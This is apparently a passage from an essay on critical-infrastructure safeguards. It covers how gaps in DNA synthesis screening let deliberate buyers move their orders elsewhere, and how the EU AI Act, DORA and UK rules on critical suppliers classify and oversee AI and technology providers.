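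Such partial coverage works well against mistakes. If a careless scientist or a faulty AI agent orders a dangerous sequence from a supplier chosen without regard to screening, the chance that the supplier checks it is about 80 per cent. Coverage works less well against a deliberate buyer because of displacement, in which a check at one supplier moves the order to another. If half the buyers whom screening would stop went to an unchecked supplier instead, screening would prevent only 40 per cent of dangerous orders. A mathematical proof that one company's screening software never misses a listed sequence would hardly change that figure. Extending ordinary checks to the companies that have none would do far more, since displacement is possible only while an unchecked supplier remains.

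The same thing could happen to verified AI. If it costs ten times as much as ordinary AI, operators have a reason to move decisions outside the niche. A water utility might keep a small verified controller on its valves and buy the daily pumping plan from an unregulated company. The pump rule would still protect the tank, but unverified AI would be making decisions about cost, pressure and maintenance. How easily operators can do this depends on how the law defines what it protects.

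### What the law counts as critical

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes some AI used in critical infrastructure. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), this category covers AI used as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system does not belong to the category merely because a power company uses it.

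The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect infrastructure, health or property but aren't needed for the system to function. Its examples are monitors of water pressure and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An AI that guards the level in the town's tank would clearly qualify. The AI that chooses the pumping rate probably would under the definition, since its failure could leave the town without water, but it fits the preamble badly because the pumps depend on it. A demand forecaster or an electricity-buying agent probably wouldn't qualify. The preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so an AI security program could crash the pump controller without having been classed as high-risk infrastructure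 AI.

For systems inside the category, the law requires documentation, robustness, incident reporting and human oversight, but not mathematical proof. It does not ban full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen mention that oversight can include built-in operating limits that the AI cannot override. A pump rule would be one such limit, so the Act already allows the niche's central device, although operators may use weaker ones.

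Laws also differ on which sectors are critical. A 2022 EU directive on critical organisations lists 11 sectors, including banking, health and food, which the AI Act's infrastructure category omits. Other parts of the Act cover some AI in those fields, such as credit scoring and medical devices.

Financial regulators instead start from the services that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure would disrupt finance widely and that firms could not easily replace. They can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and impose daily fines on those that refuse to cooperate. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence, as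 it did with the four cloud businesses. Designated suppliers must map what their own services rely on, test how they would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents.

These rules cover bad input and loss of service at the supplier. They also help regulators find shared causes of failure, because a regulator who sees many firms' contracts can spot a supplier they all use. But the rules don't require proof about AI, and they apply only to finance. If a cloud company that serves banks also runs a water utility's control software, financial regulators have no duty to ask how an outage would affect the water supply, though the utility may benefit from precautions taken for the banks.

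Some evidence suggests that regulation reduces harm. In its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that regulated industrial sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50 per cent fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and better staffed, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if regulation did more to limit damage than to keep intruders out.

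Suppliers overlap a great deal, which keeps the protected set from becoming enormous as dependencies are followed. If every company had ten essential suppliers and none overlapped, there would be 100 companies two steps away and 1,000 three steps away. The EU's financial rules apply to thousands of firms, but European supervisors named only 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. This concentration lets one cloud failure stop many banks, but it also keeps the list of critical direct suppliers short enough to regulate.
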